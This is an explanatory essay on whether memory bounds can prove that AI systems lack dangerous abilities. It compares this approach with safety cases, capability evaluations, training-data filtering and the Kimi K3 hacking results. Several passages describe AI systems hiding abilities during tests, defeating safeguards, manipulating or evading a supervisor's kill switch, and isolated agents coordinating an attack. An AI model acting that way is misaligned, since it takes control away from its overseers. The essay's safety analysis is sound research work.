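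A learner can learn this rule without any samples by running the program on each of the 2^800 possible files and watching for a crash. The streaming theorems allow unlimited computation within a step and don't count the memory used for it, so this search takes no working memory in their model. Even if all memory counted, the learner would need only enough to run the program, plus 100 bytes for the current file and a 30-bit step counter.

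This method would take far longer than the age of the universe, but it still rules out a certificate based on memory alone. Such a certificate would have to hold even for learners with unlimited computing time, and the claim is false for those learners. For a real system, the limit is time, but a proof about time would have to show that no fast program can find these flaws, which is close to famous open problems in computer science.

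Because programs can compute parities, a learner with too little memory cannot learn the behavior of every program from random examples. But an attacker may need only one flaw in one widely used program. People wrote that program for a purpose, which gives an attacker many more clues than a random rule would.

The data don't fit either, because an agent with a copy of the program can choose its own inputs and observe the results.

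### How developers argue that a system is too weak

AI developers can instead support the claim that a system cannot do something dangerous with a safety case, a structured argument that deploying the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues compared the possible arguments to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may not be the kind of person who steals (trustworthiness). The head of a security service may also vouch for the diamond's safety, just as a developer might rely on the judgment of a trusted AI adviser (deference).

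An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer publishes the model and removes all restrictions. A red team lists ways the system or its users could cause a catastrophe. It then designs harmless proxy tasks that the system would have to master before it could carry out any of those plans. For biological weapons, a proxy task might be answering questions about the relevant biology. The developer trains the system on human demonstrations of the tasks and checks that it still fails.

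This argument still requires showing that the training was good enough to bring out any hidden ability, that the red team didn't overlook a plan attackers would find, and that the system will remain incapable during deployment, even if it keeps learning. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers weapon-making steps it didn't know before.

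A memory bound would be most useful for that last claim. If it applied, it would cover every way of learning from the conversations, so the developer wouldn't have to guess which training method works best. But it wouldn't help the developer show that failing the proxy task means failing at the real one. In a proof, the concept class takes the place of the proxy task, and learning a random parity is much less related to making a weapon than answering biology questions is.

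### Where inability arguments stand now

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that evaluations strongly suggested that AI systems could not autonomously develop biological weapons or survive and replicate on the internet. They considered this kind of evidence strong but rated its scalability to more capable systems as weak. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, would probably have some of these dangerous abilities.

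Some developers lost confidence in the argument as it applied to biology within about a year. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

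*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both inability arguments and control arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Control arguments would fail because it becomes hard to show that a red team has found the best attack once a system is about as capable as human experts. Developers would then have to argue that the system reliably behaves as intended, even though it could do harm.

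### What evaluations offer instead

Tests have already found dangerous hacking ability in a model that anyone can download. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the model shortly before the planned release of its weights. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the evaluators had given the model initial access.

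A single success refutes the claim that a system cannot do a task, but it is weaker evidence of how often the system will succeed. One success in ten attempts is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Failures provide much weaker evidence. If a system fails in all of m independent attempts, the 95 percent upper limit on its success rate is about 3/m. Three hundred failures in a row therefore show only that the rate is probably below 1 percent. To show that it is below one in 10 million, testers would need 30 million failures in a row.

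Even then, the result would apply only to the prompts, tools and training that the testers used, and users often find better ones later. A system might also hide its abilities during a test, which is one reason Clymer and colleagues recommend training it on the task before concluding that it can't do the task.

They also recommend testing easier versions of each task, to see how far a system is from a dangerous level. The 32-step network attack allows this kind of comparison. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while US frontier models reached step 28.5. But an average can make a system look safer than it is, since Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its attempts.

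Despite these limits, an evaluation has an advantage over a memory bound because it tests the actual system on something close to the actual skill, so nobody has to express hacking as a concept class. It can also show that a safeguard doesn't work. According to Forkast, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in these tests.

### Withholding the data

If limiting memory doesn't keep a system from learning something, a developer can try filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents that might teach facts related to biological weapons.

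The stricter of the two filters used a list of terms taken from 24,453 documents on the subject. It dropped any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the training documents. The other filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model and kept or dropped them based on its output.

The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop noticeably.

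The ignorance was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models still failed to learn much of the missing knowledge. A few hundred steps are usually enough for attackers to undo safeguards added after the main training. This resistance supports an inability argument because it suggests that the knowledge is absent from the models, not merely suppressed.

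The models had plenty of room to store the text, so a lack of memory doesn't explain the result. The 305 million tokens were two passes over about 150 million tokens of text. With a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, storing that text word for word takes at most 2.4 billion bits, and a model of this size can hold almost 14 billion at two bits per parameter. Two passes weren't enough to teach the models the text, which fits the earlier finding that models need many exposures to store a fact.

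The protection disappeared when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstracts this way. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put the relevant text in the prompt.

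O'Brien and colleagues stress that their tests can't establish the worst case, since a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed. They also think an attacker could have trouble getting good training data. The harmless collection of documents and questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000.

In principle, withholding data could support a proof, as it does for a random key that a system has never seen in use. But facts about biology aren't random. They are connected to many other facts that a filter leaves in place, and a capable system may be able to work out the missing facts from those.

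### Hacking skill without hacking data

Moonshot AI tried a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. The model's hacking ability rose steadily as this training increased. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both from the public version's training but kept the general programming tasks.

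Moonshot measured the effect with recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
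| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks before the additional training, so this result doesn't show how well a model would do if it had never seen any hacking material.

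O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, which may explain the contrast with the biology experiment. Writing an exploit also takes a general understanding of how programs work, and a developer who removed everything that teaches this would no longer have a useful programming model. Therefore, no certificate could truthfully state that a good programming model has no information relevant to hacking.

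### Small models

A strict memory limit would force developers to use small models, but these can already hold some of the knowledge in question. The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so one 80-gigabyte accelerator could store five copies. It scored just over 50 percent on the full set of biology questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. This score somewhat overstates its knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent. The researchers used harder versions of the test for their main comparisons.

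Making a weapon also takes much more than answering such questions, and may require laboratory skills and long planning. The experiment shows that a model of this size can store the facts, but not that it could use them.

For hacking, the evidence comes from much larger models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, a hundred times as much as the biology model, so an 80-gigabyte limit would keep anyone from running it in this form. The limit wouldn't rule out a smaller model with the same skill, especially if Li is right that better training compresses skills.

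### Where a memory bound could help

The case for memory bounds is strongest for narrow systems whose hardware enforces the limit. Suppose an AI system controls a machine and has one megabyte of writable memory, a fixed program and no network connection. A safety switch can stop or restart the machine and should accept commands only from a human supervisor. The AI system can observe everything that passes between the supervisor and the switch.

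A scheme based on Raz's theorem can protect the switch. The switch and the supervisor's device share a random key of 15,000 bits, or about 1.9 kilobytes. For each command, the switch sends 100 new random strings, and the device answers each with the parity of the key bits that the string selects. Even after 2^350 of these answers, the AI system will almost certainly not have found the key, so its chance of answering 100 new strings correctly is about 2^(−100). Each command takes about 190 kilobytes of random bits, which is a modest amount.

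This protection wouldn't weaken if the AI system became more intelligent, because the theorem already assumes unlimited computing power. Only more memory, a different kind of data or outside information about the key could help the system. By contrast, it becomes harder to argue from tests that a system is unable to do something as the system becomes more capable.

Ordinary cryptography could protect the switch with a much shorter key, but it would rely on the unproven assumption that nobody can find a fast attack. The memory bound relies instead on how much memory the hardware has, which engineers can inspect. As in Raz's encryption scheme, the designer must also prevent the AI system from sending its own strings to the supervisor's device.

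In a safety case, such a proof would be one part of a control argument. The other parts would have to show that the system cannot read the key from the supervisor's device, persuade the supervisor to issue a command, or disable the machine's brakes without using the switch. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks from each route, and the proof reduces only one of these risks, to almost zero.

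The same is true of the memory limit. If inspectors have a one in 1,000 chance of missing a hidden connection to other storage, the argument can't guarantee a risk below one in 1,000, even though the theorem's bound is 2^(−100). Such connections do occur. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated an attack through a shared message board.
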